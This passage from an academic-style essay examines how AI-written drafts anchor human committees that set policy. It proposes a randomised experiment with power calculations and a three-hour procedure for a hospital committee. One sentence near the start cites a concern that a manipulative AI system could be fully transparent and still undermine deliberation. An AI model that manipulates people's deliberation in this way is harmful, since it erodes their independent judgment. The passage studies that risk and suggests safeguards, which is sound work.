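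Li and colleagues show the value of this by publishing their chatbot's full instructions, so readers can see that it was allowed to introduce a competing consideration. But instructions don't show what a model learned in training, and Enríquez and colleagues point out that a manipulative system could be completely open about how it works and still undermine deliberation. A record is useful only if somebody has the time and the standing to object to what is in it. Keeping a record may also discourage candour, so a panel could publish its texts and votes without attributing early notes to individual members.

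Scheduled review lets people correct a draft's effect on the adopted text after its influence on their thinking has worn off and real cases have tested the rules. But by then that text has become the status quo. Reviewers who start by reading it will face the same anchoring problem as the original panel, and everyone's familiarity with it will be an added argument for keeping it. They should first look at difficult cases and complaints, write down how they would have decided them, and only then compare their answers with the text.

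A stronger version makes the framework expire unless the panel decides to renew it. But if expiry would leave a hospital with no policy at all, whoever drafts the replacement gains power, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Keeping the old text in force for a fixed period after a failed vote would reduce that power.

### The missing experiment

The evidence for these safeguards would be much easier to interpret if we knew how strongly a draft influences a panel. A randomised experiment could measure this. Researchers would randomly assign groups of five to one of four starting points, and each group would then write a rule on when an AI model should refuse a request.

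| Starting point | What it is for |
|---|---|
| An AI draft that favours caution | Comparison with the permissive draft shows how far a draft's position moves the result |
| An AI draft that favours helping the user | As above |
| A human draft written from the same instructions as the cautious AI draft | Shows whether it matters that AI wrote the text |
| No draft | Shows where groups end up by themselves, and which options the drafts suppress |

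All groups would first read the same briefing, containing every fact and argument that the drafts use. The drafts would add only a position and a wording, so movement towards them would be hard to explain as learning. Each condition with a draft should use several versions of it, so that a result can't come from one unusually persuasive text.

1. Members privately rate how cautious the rule should be from 0 to 10. They don't give reasons yet, because writing them down could protect people from the draft.
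2. They read the briefing and, in three of the conditions, a draft.
3. They deliberate and vote. A clause needs a majority to enter the text in every condition, which keeps default effects out.
4. They privately rate the rule again and decide twenty concrete cases.
5. They read a draft with the opposite leaning and say whether they would change anything.
6. A month later, they repeat the ratings and the cases.

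Researchers would measure narrowing by counting the options and reasons raised in each discussion. To test how well groups review a text, they could also plant a clause that contradicts the group's instructions and leave out an obvious option, such as referring users to a person who could help. They would then record how often groups keep the clause and restore the option. If the adopted texts differ between conditions but private ratings don't, members probably kept wording they didn't believe in. If the cautious AI draft and the human draft have the same effect, the remedy should apply to human drafts as well as AI drafts.

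The main comparison, between the two AI drafts, determines how many people the study needs. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the usual formula gives

people per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

This assumes that everyone answers independently. Members of a group influence each other, so five of them provide less information than five strangers. If the correlation between members' answers is 0.1, the number becomes

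175 × (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1) = 245

or 49 groups of five. With four conditions, the experiment needs 980 people in 196 groups. Li and colleagues managed twice as many groups, though theirs were smaller and met for only ten minutes.

Even 49 groups per condition could be too few. Deliberation tends to make group members more alike, and if the correlation within groups were 0.5, each condition would need 525 people. The real effect might also be smaller than 0.3. The opinion shift in Jakesch's writing experiment was about 0.2, and detecting that would take about 550 people per condition even with the lower correlation. Differences between the adopted rules are harder to detect because each group produces only one final text. With 49 groups per condition, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.57 standard deviations or more. A pilot study should therefore estimate the correlation,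 and the researchers should decide in advance which comparison matters most.

### A procedure for a body short of time

Until someone runs that experiment, institutions have to choose safeguards on incomplete evidence. Suppose a hospital committee of ten has one afternoon to adopt a ten-clause policy on who gets a scarce treatment. The following three-hour plan gives priority to measures that take little time, have some evidence behind them, and still help if others fail.

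1. **Before the meeting.** Staff write a one-page briefing and ask two models for drafts with opposite leanings. They save the instructions and all the drafts. Nobody on the committee sees the drafts yet.
2. **15 minutes.** Members privately write the rule they would choose, their main reason, and the people it could harm. They add the strongest objection to it, so that they don't only rehearse their own side.
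3. **20 minutes.** Each member reads out their notes without interruption. Someone records every option and every affected group in the members' own words.
4. **25 minutes.** Members read the drafts, half of them starting with one and half with the other. They mark anything on the committee's list that neither draft covers.
5. **15 minutes.** The committee agrees on the options still missing. A model may suggest more, but only after members have finished.
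6. **80 minutes.** Members vote privately on every clause, and a clause needs a majority to get in. They discuss any that someone has questioned, starting with the most disputed. Before a second vote on those, each member writes one reason for their choice.
7. **25 minutes.** They read the whole text for conflicts, vote on it, and set a date to review it against real cases. Staff then publish the record.

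If the committee has only two hours, it should drop the second draft before the private notes. The notes take 15 minutes and supply most of the list of omissions, while a second draft adds reading time and may have the same gaps as the first. The committee could also postpone the less urgent clauses.

If the committee has only a few minutes, as in an emergency, it may do better starting from an AI text, as the people with 10 minutes did in the experiment by Zhi and colleagues. It should then adopt the result as a temporary rule for the cases at hand and write the lasting policy later from a blank page.
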